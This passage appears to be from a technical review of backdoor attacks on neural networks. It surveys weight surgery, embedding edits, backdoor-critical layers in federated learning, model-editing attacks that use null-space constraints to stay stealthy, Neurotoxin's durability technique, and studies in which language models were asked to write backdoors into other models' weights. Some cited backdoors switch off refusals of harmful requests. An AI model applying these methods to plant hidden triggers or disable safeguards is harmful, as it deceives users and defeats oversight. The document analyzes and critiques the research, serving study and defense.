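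Neural network surgery, a method from 2021, implants a backdoor by changing only a fraction of the weights. Zhang and colleagues report fractions of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ on CIFAR-10, $10^{-4}$ on text classification and 0.25 on dialogue. That amounts to between 2 and 200 weights for CIFAR-10 in a network of 20 million, and about 11,000 for text classification in BERT. Dialogue probably requires a much larger fraction because the backdoor has to make the model produce different sentences in many contexts, while a classifier's backdoor only has to raise the logit of one label.

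Changing few weights spares clean inputs only if those inputs make little use of them. In the linear review classifier, the weight on the botanical word affects only reviews that contain it. A constant added to the logit for "positive" shifts every review. Each is a single number, so a count can't tell the harmless change from the harmful one. (Some attacks choose weights that ordinary training rarely moves, which is a separate criterion.)

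The results for surgery are mixed. With 640 CIFAR-10 images, it kept the full ASR, unlike the L2 penalty and EWC, and had a lower KL than either. On IMDB, it recovered 4.7 points of accuracy and had the lowest KL of all the methods. But on Tiny-ImageNet, it lost about one more point of accuracy than unrestricted fine-tuning and had a higher KL. Dumford and Scheirer found in 2018 that changing fewer parameters can greatly reduce the disturbance to a network's behavior, but the Tiny-ImageNet result shows that it doesn't always.

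Surgery also makes larger changes to the weights it selects. On CIFAR-10, the norm of its weight changes was 1.449, close to the 1.510 for unrestricted fine-tuning. If surgery changed 200 of the network's roughly 21 million weights, the typical change was about 0.1, some 300 times as large as in unrestricted fine-tuning. Such concentrated changes can leave traces in the weights.

### Edits to the trigger word's embedding

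An attacker can confine the change to the vector that a language model uses to represent the trigger word. The model begins by looking up each token's vector in an embedding table, so its layers process any input without the trigger token exactly as before. For a text classifier, the outputs on such inputs are then identical to the clean model's. An output penalty can't guarantee this for inputs outside its reference set. Yang and colleagues proposed a backdoor of this kind in 2021 to minimize side effects.

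The guarantee is of little use if the trigger word is common. The edited vector is the same in every sentence, whether the attacker or an ordinary reviewer wrote it, and the unchanged later layers have no way to distinguish the two. An edit to "film" would therefore affect a large share of reviews.

Rare words can cause the same problem when the model splits them into pieces. The trigger phrases that Khilar lists break into four to seven tokens each, and one of those tokens is often a colon. Editing the colon's vector would affect any text that contains a colon, even without the rest of the phrase. The attacker can instead edit just the rarer pieces, but this may weaken the trigger, and other words that contain those pieces may still activate the backdoor.

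Many language models also use the embedding table a second time, at the output. The logit for token $k$ is then the dot product of its vector $e_k$ and the model's final internal state $h(x)$:

$$s_k(x) = e_k \cdot h(x)$$

If the attacker changes $e_k$ by $\Delta$, the trigger token's logit changes by $\Delta \cdot h(x)$ on every input, including those without the trigger. This directly affects only how likely the model is to write the trigger token, and it does not occur in models with a separate output table.

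Khilar reports that the TrojFM attack had an attack success rate of 93.5% to 98.3% after tuning only the embedding vectors of the trigger tokens. The reported share of changed parameters in Llama-3-8B is $1.96\times10^{-5}$%, or about 1,600 parameters. That figure can't be right if TrojFM changes whole vectors, because one vector in that model has 4,096 entries. Even a whole vector, though, is only about $5\times10^{-5}$% of the model. An auditor with the clean embedding table could find such an edit by comparing its rows with those of the suspect model.

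A backdoor doesn't need the embedding table, however, since Khilar's own backdoors worked without any change to it.

### One channel in each layer

An attacker can separate the trigger from clean inputs in a similar way in image networks. Each convolutional layer consists of parallel channels that respond to different patterns. The attacker can take over a narrow path of channels from input to output, as few as one per layer, and make it respond to the trigger. The path exchanges almost no signals with the other channels until the last layer, where it raises the logit for the attacker's label.

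This design approximates the ideal in *BadNets*, where a separate network detects the trigger, without adding anything to the architecture. If $a(x)$ is the path's response to input $x$, the logit for the attacker's label becomes

$$s_t^*(x) = \tilde{s}_t(x) + \kappa\, a(x)$$

Here $\tilde{s}_t(x)$ is the network's logit without the channels on the path, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the payload. Either term can damage behavior on clean inputs, because the network loses whatever the replaced channels did and the path may respond to a clean image that resembles the trigger.

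The first kind of damage depends mainly on the width of the network. A path one channel wide takes up less than 2% of a layer with 64 channels but 12.5% of a layer with 8. The second kind depends on the trigger. An attacker can construct the path without any training data, but then can't measure how often clean images activate it.

Zhuang and colleagues tested a path attack by Qi and colleagues (2022), which needs neither the training data nor knowledge of the model's existing weights. Their version for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, replaced about 3% of the parameters. In federated learning with plain averaging, its average attack success rate (ASR) was about 98%. Clean accuracy was 79.8%, close to the 80.4% under another attack, but the comparison doesn't include an unattacked model. Defenses that compare participants' models reduced the ASR to below 5%, because the attack changed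 those few parameters enough to make the model stand out.

### Backdoor-critical layers

Zhuang and colleagues propose that most of a backdoor's effect usually comes from a few backdoor-critical layers. They find these layers by training a clean model, training a copy of it further on poisoned data, and exchanging layers between the two. For each layer $\ell$, they put the clean version into the backdoored model and measure the fall in ASR:

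$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{backdoored, with clean layer } \ell}$$

They then copy layers from the backdoored model into the clean one, in decreasing order of $\Delta_\ell$, until the clean model's ASR reaches a set share of the backdoored model's. The copied layers are the critical ones. Removing a layer tests whether it is necessary for the backdoor, and copying layers tests whether they are sufficient.

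In a five-layer image network, replacing a single layer of the backdoored model with its clean version disabled the trigger, and copying the backdoored version of that layer into the clean model was enough to make the trigger work. However, judging by the published layer sizes, that layer contains about 98% of the network's weights, so the effect is concentrated in one layer but not necessarily in a small part of the model.

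Larger networks provide better evidence. In one series of tests on ResNet-18, at most 10 of 62 layers were critical. This count treats weights, biases and normalization constants as separate layers. No bias was critical, so the critical share is larger among the layers that hold most of the weights. In BERT and a smaller version of it, less than a quarter of all layers were critical, but about half of the weight layers were.

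Zhuang and colleagues also ran a control in which the attacker poisoned the same number of non-critical layers. The server in this federated test used a filter that rejects unusual updates.

| Network | ASR, critical layers | ASR, same number of other layers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 83.86% | 3.36% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.90% | 46.48% |

The filter accepted 98.5% of the malicious updates in the control, so rejection doesn't explain the lower rates. The choice of layers clearly matters, though an ASR of 46% on ResNet-18 means the non-critical layers can also support much of a backdoor. The control matched the number of layers but not necessarily the number of weights, so some of the difference may come from layer size. The attacker also took the non-critical layers from a model whose layers had all been trained together. Training only those layers might have produced a stronger backdoor.

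The paper's claim that removing even one critical layer leads to a low ASR is too strong. In another of its federated tests, the ASR stayed high after the attacker left out a random 60% of the critical layers.

Which layers are critical depends on the trigger. On ResNet-18, about 9% of layers were critical for a fixed pattern, 41% for a trigger that varies from image to image, and 7% for a photo filter applied to the whole image. The last layer was critical for all three fixed patterns that Zhuang and colleagues tried, but not for the photo filter. The critical layers were usually the same when training started from different random weights.

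If only the last layer is changed, the features that reach it are the same as in the clean model. The analysis of the linear classifier then applies, and clean outputs change little if clean inputs rarely activate the trigger's feature. Changing an early layer, however, affects the input to every later layer. Some critical layers may come early, so confining a backdoor to critical layers doesn't guarantee that clean behavior stays the same.

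The accuracy results are inconclusive. With plain averaging, poisoning only the critical layers gave about the same clean accuracy as ordinary data poisoning. With the filter, VGG19's accuracy was 75.4% under the layer attack and 79.9% under the ordinary attack, but the filter mostly rejected the ordinary attack's updates. The filter also accepted fewer honest updates during the layer attack (56% instead of 69%), which may explain part of the lower accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues don't compare individual answers with a clean model's, so instance-wise consistency is unknown.

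### Layers that serve poorly

Some layers of a language model are poor places for a backdoor. Khilar reports that BadEdit, which calculates weight changes directly instead of training them, worked almost perfectly in the intermediate layers of GPT2-XL but was weakest when confined to the first ten or last five of the model's 48 layers. One possible explanation is that the early layers haven't yet combined the pieces of the trigger, while the last few leave too little computation to turn it into a payload. Khilar cites a separate finding that a trigger's internal representation is complete by 7.5% to 25% of a network's depth, or roughly layers 4 to 12 in a 48-layer model.

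The best location for a backdoor differs between models. In the BERT classifiers that Zhuang and colleagues tested, the critical layers were attention and linear layers, with the attention layers nearer the output. The final layer, which is often critical in image networks, was not critical in these classifiers. In an older word-prediction network, the only critical layer was the encoder, which in such models is normally the table of word vectors. The backdoor's location in that network is therefore consistent with the embedding edits.

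Khilar's experiments suggest that training can also spread a backdoor over more layers than necessary. Resetting four consecutive layers to their clean values never disabled the trigger. In three models, the trigger failed only after Khilar reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively. Yet when Khilar froze the first six layers during training, the ASR was still 100%. A layer that is important in one backdoored model can therefore be unnecessary for the same backdoor in another.

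If either of two layers can support the backdoor alone, removing them one at a time has no effect on it, so a layer-by-layer search makes both appear unimportant. This redundancy also makes repair harder. Khilar restored all the weights that a detection method had examined in the early layers, and the attack success rate stayed at 97%.

### Later work on critical layers

*Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a layer often works poorly after being moved from a backdoored model to a clean one. Both the attack success rate and clean accuracy can fall, because the layer was trained alongside layers that processed their inputs differently. The exchange test therefore partly measures whether a layer is compatible with the model it is moved into, and it can miss layers that would support a backdoor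 after further training.

When the moved layers were allowed to readjust, the ASR on ResNet-18 with plain averaging was 96.7%, compared with 84.8% for the 2023 method. These figures come from the best runs, so they may overstate the typical difference. The critical layers stayed largely the same from round to round, and searching for them less often made little difference. Zhuang and colleagues had also found similar sets of critical layers across rounds, but when they used only the set from the first round, the ASR fell to 37.9%. The sets are apparently stable over short periods but not over all of training.

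Foroughi and colleagues' figures are too noisy to establish their conclusion that the attack doesn't significantly reduce clean accuracy. Under five of the six ways of combining updates that they tested, the attacked model was more accurate than the unattacked one, in one case by 5 points, and there is no clear reason why a backdoor would improve accuracy that much. For four of the six, they also report two different accuracies for the attacked model, with the largest gap between 75.2% and 70.0%. A loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed among differences this large.

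Defenders can use the concentration of a backdoor in particular layers. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, describe a server that looks for layers in which participants' updates point in unusually different directions. For $N$ participants, the score of layer $\ell$ is the average cosine distance between their updates $\Delta_i^\ell$:

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \frac{\Delta_i^\ell \cdot \Delta_j^\ell}{\|\Delta_i^\ell\|\,\|\Delta_j^\ell\|}\right)$$

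The server selects the five layers with the highest scores and uses them to identify suspicious participants. It doesn't need to know the trigger or have a backdoored model for comparison. After a further check, it replaces only the selected layers of a suspicious update with the corresponding layers from a similar trusted participant. It then gives the repaired update less weight in the average.

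The main tests used four image datasets divided unevenly among the participants, a fifth of whom were malicious. With the defense, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 2.1% for all three types of attack. On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the average ASR from 81.9% to 1.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.7%. Against the 2023 attack on critical layers, it held ASR to 1.1% on CIFAR-10, but it wrongly flagged 16.4% of honest participants and accuracy fell to 84.7%. On CIFAR-100, it wrongly flagged only 1.8% of honest participants.

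These results support the idea that the selected layers contain much of the backdoor. But they don't show how much of the protection comes from replacing those layers, because the server also reduces the weight of the repaired updates. Inspecting each layer isn't enough on its own. Zhuang and colleagues earlier tested a simpler filter that checked each layer separately, and their attack still had an ASR between 52% and 95%. The newer defense also needs a clear majority of honest participants. Against ordinary data poisoning on CIFAR-10, it kept the ASR below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious participants, but the ASR rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

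## Direct edits that leave clean activations alone

Even when an attacker limits the size, number or location of weight changes, the changes still have to be found by training. Model editing calculates them directly. The editor records how the model represents certain inputs internally, decides what the output for them should be, and solves an equation for the new weights. Researchers developed this technique to correct facts in language models without retraining them. It also suits backdoors, because the equation can include clean inputs and require the model to process them as before.

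### A feed-forward matrix as a memory

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. The feed-forward part computes a list of numbers $k$, called activations, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$. The layer then adds the result, $v = Wk$, to the model's running representation of the token.

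Model editing treats $W$ as a memory in which the activation $k$ is a key and the output $v$ is the value stored under it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, give the example of a key that represents "CEO of Apple" and a value that leads the model to say "Tim Cook". To change the stored fact, the editor chooses a new value for one key $k_*$. Write $r$ for the difference between the new value and the old one. The simplest suitable change to $W$ is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column and a row:

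$$\Delta = r\,a^\top, \qquad a \cdot k_* = 1$$

On any other activation $k$, the layer's output changes by $r\,(a\cdot k)$, so the side effect is the edit's full effect scaled by how strongly the row $a$ responds to $k$. The editor has to find a row that responds to $k_*$ and to little else.

ROME, a fact-editing method from 2022, chooses the row that minimizes the total squared change over a sample of clean activations. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over that sample, the solution is

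$$a = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}k_*}{k_*^\top\Sigma^{-1}k_*}, \qquad \text{typical clean change} = \frac{\|r\|}{\sqrt{k_*^\top\Sigma^{-1}k_*}}$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ directs the edit toward activations that clean text rarely uses, much as the inverse Hessian does in fine-tuning. If there is only one activation, with typical size $s$ on clean inputs and size $t$ on the edited input, the edit typically changes the output on clean inputs by $\|r\|\,s/t$. When $\|r\| = 6$, this is $6s/t$, the same as in the linear review classifier.

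### Backdoors from 15 examples

*BadEdit* applied this method to backdoors because ordinary fine-tuning had large side effects. In a preliminary test, Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on clean and poisoned film-review sentences. They then measured the model's score on CoQA, an unrelated set of questions about short texts.

| Review sentences available | ASR | Change in CoQA score |
|---|---|---|
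| 67,349 | 99.37% | −29.00% |
| 1,500 | 97.37% | −26.31% |
| 150 | 89.49% | −27.06% |
| 15 | 73.65% | −24.94% |

Using less data weakened the trigger but did little to preserve performance on the unrelated task. Some of the performance drop may again come from the fine-tuning rather than the trigger.

A backdoor is harder to write into the memory than a fact. Attention mixes the surrounding text into the trigger's activation, so the trigger has a different key in every sentence. BadEdit therefore takes a separate key and value from each of about 15 triggered examples and looks for one change that suits them all. If $K$ and $K_b$ hold the clean and triggered keys, and $V$ and $V_b$ the desired values, the goal is to minimize

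$$\|(W+\Delta)K - V\| + \|(W+\Delta)K_b - V_b\|$$

The clean values $V$ are those the model already produces, so the first term is $\|\Delta K\|$, the disturbance to clean outputs. In practice, BadEdit estimates the clean keys' covariance from sampled text and uses it as ROME does. It also includes the 15 examples in the edit without their triggers, paired with their correct labels. This second safeguard is closer to training on clean labels than to penalizing the edited model for deviating from the clean one.

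The *BadEdit* paper reports attack success rates of up to 100% with little loss on clean inputs. The attack was weaker when Li and colleagues repeated it for their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, using three newer models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two classification tasks. Its success rate was 40.0%, 20.7% and 10.9% in three of the six combinations, and below 2% in the rest. They suggest that later layers dilute an edit to only two layers. The survey doesn't give the unedited models' accuracy, so its results don't show how much the edits damaged clean behavior. One edited model scored 49.9% on a task with two labels, no better than guessing, but it may have been that poor before the edit.

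### The null-space constraint

The least-squares edit keeps the average disturbance small. A stricter edit requires every clean activation in the sample to satisfy

$$\Delta k = 0$$

If $\Delta k = 0$ for a clean activation $k$, then $(W+\Delta)k = Wk$, and the layer's output for $k$ doesn't change. A rank-one edit is a column times a row $a$, and to meet this condition for every clean activation, $a$ has to be orthogonal to all of them. The set of all such rows is the null space of the clean activations. *AlphaEdit* (2024) used this constraint to edit facts, and *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, ACL 2026) applied it to backdoors.

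Suppose the review classifier has a layer with three activations, and consider only its effect on the logit for "positive". On clean reviews, the first two activations can take any combination of values, but the third is always zero. A review with the trigger produces the activations (1, 1, 2), and the attacker wants to raise its logit by 6. The table compares the smallest weight change that achieves this with the one that also satisfies the constraint.

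| | Smallest change | Null-space change |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the three weights | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Norm of the change | 2.45 | 3 |
| Logit shift on the trigger, (1, 1, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| Logit shift on a clean review, (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Logit shift on a clean review that leaks, (1, 1, 0.1) | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The smallest change gives a clean review a third of the payload's effect. The null-space change is larger but has no effect on any review whose third activation is zero.

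The last row is a clean review that is not quite confined to two directions. Its third activation of 0.1 shifts the logit by 0.3, or 5% of the payload. If the clean model gave this review a 27% probability of being positive, the edited model gives it 33%. The shift is small because the trigger extends much further into the third direction than the review does. If the trigger's activations were (1, 1, 0.2), the third weight would have to change by 30, and the same review's logit would shift by 3, half the payload. The constraint is therefore useful only if the trigger's activations are very different from those of clean text.

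### Why real activations give only an approximate null space

Clean text does not leave whole directions empty in a real model. Yin and colleagues measured this with a singular value decomposition, which splits the sampled activations into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value for how much the sample uses it. The values fell steeply, so clean prompts mostly used a small part of the space, but many of the remaining values were small without being zero. The method treats the smallest ones as zero. If $\sigma$ is the largest singular value that it ignores and $K_0$ holds the sampled clean activations, the disturbance can be as large as

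$$\|\Delta K_0\| \le \sigma\,\|\Delta\|$$

Ignoring more directions gives the attacker more room for the trigger but raises $\sigma$, and with it the possible side effects.

Some directions look unused only because the sample is small. Yin and colleagues took one activation from each of 10,256 prompts. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models they edited, each activation is a list of 14,336 numbers. These activations can span at most 10,256 directions, so at least 4,080 would have appeared unused even if the model uses them for other text. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may weaken when real inputs differ from the reference set.

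The constraint preserves the edited layer's output only for the activation sampled at the last token of each reference prompt, but the edited matrix processes every token. If the edit changes the output at an earlier token, attention in later layers can carry that change to the last token. The final answer may therefore still change, even for a prompt in the reference set. The sample also excludes the tokens that the model generates after the prompt.

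### Measured effects of the constraint

The payload in this study is compliance with harmful requests that the clean model would refuse. Clean behavior therefore means remaining useful on ordinary tasks and refusing harmful requests when the trigger is absent. The table shows the percentage of untriggered harmful requests that each model answered before and after the edit, for four published collections. The last column gives the average share of the clean model's score that the edited model kept on tests of instruction following, truthfulness and math.

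| Model | StrongREJECT | Misuse | Do-Not-Answer | DAN | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 → 1.0 | 6.1 → 9.7 | 11.2 → 5.0 | 28.7 → 30.1 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.4 → 2.3 | 19.7 → 22.0 | 17.8 → 25.4 | 33.1 → 32.1 | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 6.3 | 11.1 → 13.1 | 18.4 → 19.6 | 41.3 → 42.7 | 97.2% |

With the trigger, the edited models answered between 46% and 85% of the requests. Without it, most answer rates changed by one to four points, and ten of the twelve rose. Two changes on Do-Not-Answer were larger, a rise of 7.6 points and a fall of 6.2. The fall makes the model safer, but it is still an unintended change in clean behavior.

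After the edit, Llama-3-8B also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (1.2%, down from 4.0%). Users might welcome that change, but the payload also reduces refusals, so a little of it could be leaking into clean inputs. The test is small, so this is only a hint.

The best evidence for the constraint comes from removing it. On Llama-3-8B and StrongREJECT, Yin and colleagues found:

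| | Answered with trigger | Answered without trigger | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the constraint | 53.5% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| Without it | 65.5% | 63.7% | 61.2% |

Without the constraint, the edit changes the model's response to almost everything, so the trigger hardly matters. The constraint restores normal behavior but lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 points. Strengthening the payload raised ASR but eventually reduced utility, and instruction following declined more than truthfulness or math.

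The constraint also failed when the trigger was an everyday word. The model answered 65.9% of harmful requests with the trigger and 61.3% without it. This fits the example in which the trigger barely extends beyond the clean directions, so a working edit has to be large and small leaks become serious. When the trigger was a rare phrase of several words, the model answered only 1.0% of harmful requests without it, but the rate with it fell to 28.8%.

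### Conflicting measurements of DualEdit

*DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) also uses a backdoor that switches off refusals. It edits the model by least squares, without an exact null-space constraint. Across seven benchmarks of general ability, the average score rose by 0.45 points on Llama-2-7B and fell by 1.92 on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.96 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Jiang and colleagues report an average drop below 1.48%, which is true only when all three models are averaged together. Scores on individual benchmarks also changed more than the averages. Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.0 points on a test of whether a sentence answers a question, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.1 points on difficult science questions.

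Yin and colleagues later tested the same attack as a baseline and found more damage on open-ended tasks. DualEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score for following instructions from 32.6 to 19.8, while its truthfulness score stayed level and its math score fell by only two points. None of the seven benchmarks in the original study measures the quality of free-form answers, which may be why the damage escaped notice. (Yin and colleagues were comparing DualEdit with their own method, so an independent test would be more convincing.)

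The two papers' results even conflict on whether the edit makes the model more or less safe without the trigger. Both tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B on three of the same collections of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of these requests that the model answered without the trigger, before and after the edit.

| Collection | Jiang and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
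| Misuse | 14.5 → 4.6 | 6.1 → 13.6 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 4.7 → 4.8 | 11.2 → 19.8 |
| DAN | 15.4 → 16.7 | 28.7 → 38.7 |

Jiang and colleagues used an open-source classifier to judge the answers, and Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with a scoring guide. The choice of judge could explain the different starting rates, but it less easily explains why the Misuse rates changed in opposite directions. The original measurements also seem noisy. The unedited Qwen2.5-7B answered 31.0% of the DAN requests without the trigger but only 11.5% with it, though the trigger should not affect a clean model. Changes of a few percentage points in these rates are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

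Jiang and colleagues also tested BadEdit with the same payload. Its ASR was 46% to 67%, well above the survey's results on smaller models. Whether an edit works evidently depends a good deal on the model and the payload.

### Language models as weight editors

In all these methods, researchers choose the layer and derive the equation. In two studies from November 2026, a language model instead edited another model's weights from a written description of the backdoor. This follows work on weight-space programming, in which language models read and change neural network weights much as they would source code.

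In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) let the editing model inspect the weights but gave it no task data and did not let it run the target model or compute gradients. The payload was always a fixed wrong label. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a working backdoor in all three target models, with an attack success rate of 100% in each.

| Target model | Changed parameters | Clean accuracy | Clean inputs wrongly given the attacker's label |
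|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 6 | 94.99% → 94.99% | 0.61% → 0.61% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 83,407 | 91.96% → 90.53% | 1.11% → 1.76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, news topics | 119,300 | 94.79% → 94.50% | 0.70% → 0.95% |

The digit classifier is close to the ideal case for this kind of edit. Its trigger was a bright patch in a corner that is blank in almost every handwritten digit. A weight on a blank pixel is multiplied by zero, so changing it has no effect on clean images where that pixel is blank. These pixels define a null space of the clean data, which an attacker can find without running the model.

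Photographs have no such blank corner, which probably explains much of the damage to ResNet-18. Its clean accuracy fell by 1.43 points, or 143 of the 10,000 test images. About 58 of these errors were new false positives, out of the 9,000 images outside the attacker's class. The other 85 or so were ordinary misclassifications, so most of the damage came from disturbing the normal task, not from the backdoor activating on clean images. The direct edit changed less than 1% of the weights, but ordinary data poisoning harmed clean behavior about as much, with an accuracy of 90.67% and a false positive rate of 1.82%. Poisoning had a lower ASR, at 94.58%.

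Results from the other four editing models confirm that a small edit can damage clean behavior. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed only 29,769 parameters of ResNet-18, the fewest of any successful edit. The trigger worked every time, but clean accuracy fell to 69.47%, and the edited model gave the attacker's label to 24.41% of clean images from other classes. On the news classifier, only GPT-6 Astra's backdoor worked, but two of the failed attempts still reduced clean accuracy, to 80.73% and 75.52%. Wang, Lu and Li had no complete record of attempts, so their results describe the models that the editors returned, not how often a request succeeds.

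The second study is by Liu and colleagues, whose near-trigger controls showed how widely a backdoor can misfire. Their editor was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but it had several hundred labeled reviews and could run the target model to record activations and test its edits. It implanted a working backdoor in all 18 sessions, at an average cost of $1.74. The targets and tasks differ from those of Wang, Lu and Li, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that access to activations matters a great deal, since an editor that can't observe clean activations has to guess which directions they leave free.

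In all 18 sessions, the editor arrived at a version of the orthogonality idea without being told to use it. It solved a system of equations to cancel the edit's response to inputs without the exact trigger. In one session on SmolLM3, an early edit misclassified a third of the negative reviews that contained a near-trigger. The editor subtracted the average activation of untriggered inputs from its row, and those errors disappeared from the development reviews. The finished edit changed nearly all of the 22.5 million entries in one matrix, but its norm was only 0.54% of the matrix's norm.

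The editor made its final change in the last layer in 17 of the 18 sessions. In one Llama-3.2 session, the first layer's activations separated the exact trigger from similar strings by a factor of at most 5, and the last layer's by a factor of 60. By the last layer, attention has combined the trigger with its context, so the edit can use a direction that similar strings hardly share. The one edit to a middle layer, in a small Qwen model, needed a relative weight change of 7.56%, compared with 0.91% to 2.74% in the other Qwen sessions. That model also lost 6.25 points on math problems, the largest such loss in the study.

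In another Llama-3.2 session, the editor made a different kind of edit, rewriting a single neuron in the last layer. This changed 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the model. The attack success rate was 99.8% on film reviews and 100% on business reviews. Error rates on the near-trigger controls rose by at most 0.05 points, and Liu and colleagues measured no change on clean reviews or math problems.

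A neuron can be this selective because it can output almost nothing until its input crosses a threshold, whereas a rank-one change to $W$ passes on every leak in proportion to its size. In the three-activation example, a neuron that output zero whenever the third activation was below 1 would have no effect on the clean review whose leak is 0.1.

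## Updates confined to weights that clean training rarely changes

A backdoor may disappear after the attacker implants it, because the model often goes on training. This can happen quickly in federated learning, where honest devices keep sending updates after the attacker has left, and those updates change the weights that the backdoor depends on. Some attackers therefore change only weights that honest training is unlikely to move. These weights may still matter to clean behavior, and the measurements give little evidence that they don't.

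### Why backdoors fade in federated learning

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, explain the fading with a backdoor that depends on a single weight. The attacker raises the weight and leaves. If the clean task also uses that weight, an honest update may sooner or later pull it back down. If each round had the same chance $q$ of erasing the change, the chance that the backdoor survives $n$ rounds would be

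$$(1-q)^n$$

This falls to one half after about 14 rounds when $q$ is 5%, and after about 69 rounds when $q$ is 1%. Real backdoors depend on many weights and fade gradually, but they also last longer when honest updates disturb the attacker's weights less often.

How quickly the backdoor fades also depends on the honest devices' data. In two image tests where the attacker wanted the model to confuse one ordinary class with another, an unmodified attack lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 but 943 on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Panda and colleagues point out that with a hundred classes, each device has fewer images related to the backdoor, so honest updates are less likely to correct the mistake.

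### How Neurotoxin chooses its weights

Most of a gradient's norm usually lies in a small share of its entries. Neurotoxin takes advantage of this. The attacker's device receives the joint model in every round, so it can work out how much the previous round changed each weight. It treats this as a forecast of the next round's honest update. It then trains on poisoned data as usual, except that it doesn't touch the weights with the largest forecast changes. If $S$ is the set of excluded weights and $g_b$ is the backdoor gradient, the attacker uses

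$$\tilde g_{b,i} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \in S \\ g_{b,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The set $S$ contains the top $k$% of weights, ranked by the size of the honest gradient. With $k = 5$, the published algorithm excludes the top 5% and lets the attacker change the other 95%. The paper confusingly also describes the attack as confined to the "bottom-k%" of weights, a phrase that Abacha and colleagues repeat. Taken literally, that would allow changes only to the 5% of weights with the smallest gradients. In the experiments, $k = 0$ is the ordinary attack with no restriction, which confirms that the top $k$% is excluded.

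The table shows an example model with five weights. The attacker and the honest devices each lower their own loss by subtracting 0.1 times its gradient from the weights. The honest devices' gradient is the same in every round.

| Weight | Honest gradient | Backdoor gradient | Change by an unrestricted attacker | Next honest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | −1.5 | +0.15 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
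| 3 | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −2.0 | 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

Weights 1 and 4 account for 99% of the honest gradient's squared norm. The next honest update more than reverses the attacker's changes to both, but it reverses less than a third of the change to weight 2 and a quarter of the change to weight 3. With $k$ at 40%, Neurotoxin excludes weights 1 and 4 and changes only the other three.

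With the restriction, the attacker needs more rounds to implant the backdoor. To a first approximation, one unrestricted step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.45, while one restricted step lowers it by only 0.20. The restriction also protects clean behavior in this example, where the unrestricted step raises the clean loss by about 0.74 and the restricted step raises it by about 0.04. That benefit depends on the clean and backdoor gradients conflicting in the excluded weights, which they do here but may not do in a real model.

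### How long the backdoors lasted

Zhang, Panda and colleagues measure durability by a backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attacker leaves for which the attack success rate (ASR) stays above a threshold, normally 50%:

$$\text{lifespan} = \max\{t : \mathrm{ASR}_t > 50\%\}$$

Here $t$ counts the rounds since the attacker stopped taking part. (In words, the paper defines lifespan as the first round below the threshold. The two versions can differ considerably if the ASR dips and recovers.)

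The study covered two next-word prediction tasks, two sentiment classification tasks and six image classification tasks. The simulated networks had 1,000 to 8,000 devices, and ten took part in each round of the main tests. The attacker controlled one of the ten for a limited number of rounds, at least 40, and supplied between about 0.2% and 1% of all updates. The server always used norm clipping, a defense that scales down any update whose norm exceeds a limit.

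The best-known result comes from a small word-prediction network trained on Reddit posts. In the rounds after a 40-round attack, the ordinary backdoor's ASR fell below 50% within 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The next table gives lifespans on the same task for three sets of trigger phrases, first for the ordinary attack and then for Neurotoxin.

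| Trigger set | 40 rounds with the attacker | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 11 → 67 | 18 → 110 | 44 → 197 | 55 → 235 |
| Set 2 | 17 → 70 | 25 → 105 | 78 → 123 | 108 → 173 |
| Set 3 | 18 → 54 | 63 → 147 | 124 → 235 | 159 → 173 |

The paper describes the 11-to-67 result as lasting "5X longer", though the ratio is about six. Its abstract claims only that the method can double durability, which is a better summary, since the ratios in the table range from 1.1 to 6.1 and tend to shrink as the attacker gets more rounds. Evidently, a longer attack produces a fairly durable backdoor even without restricting the weights. The entries also look noisy. For trigger set 3, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 235 to 173 when the attacker had 20 more rounds, which is hard to explain except by chance.

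Neurotoxin's advantage was largest for triggers made of common words. When the trigger was a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 122. The ordinary attack usually lasted longest on trigger set 3, which includes phrases with unusual place names that honest users seldom type. This fits the linear example, in which a trigger on a rare feature fades slowly.

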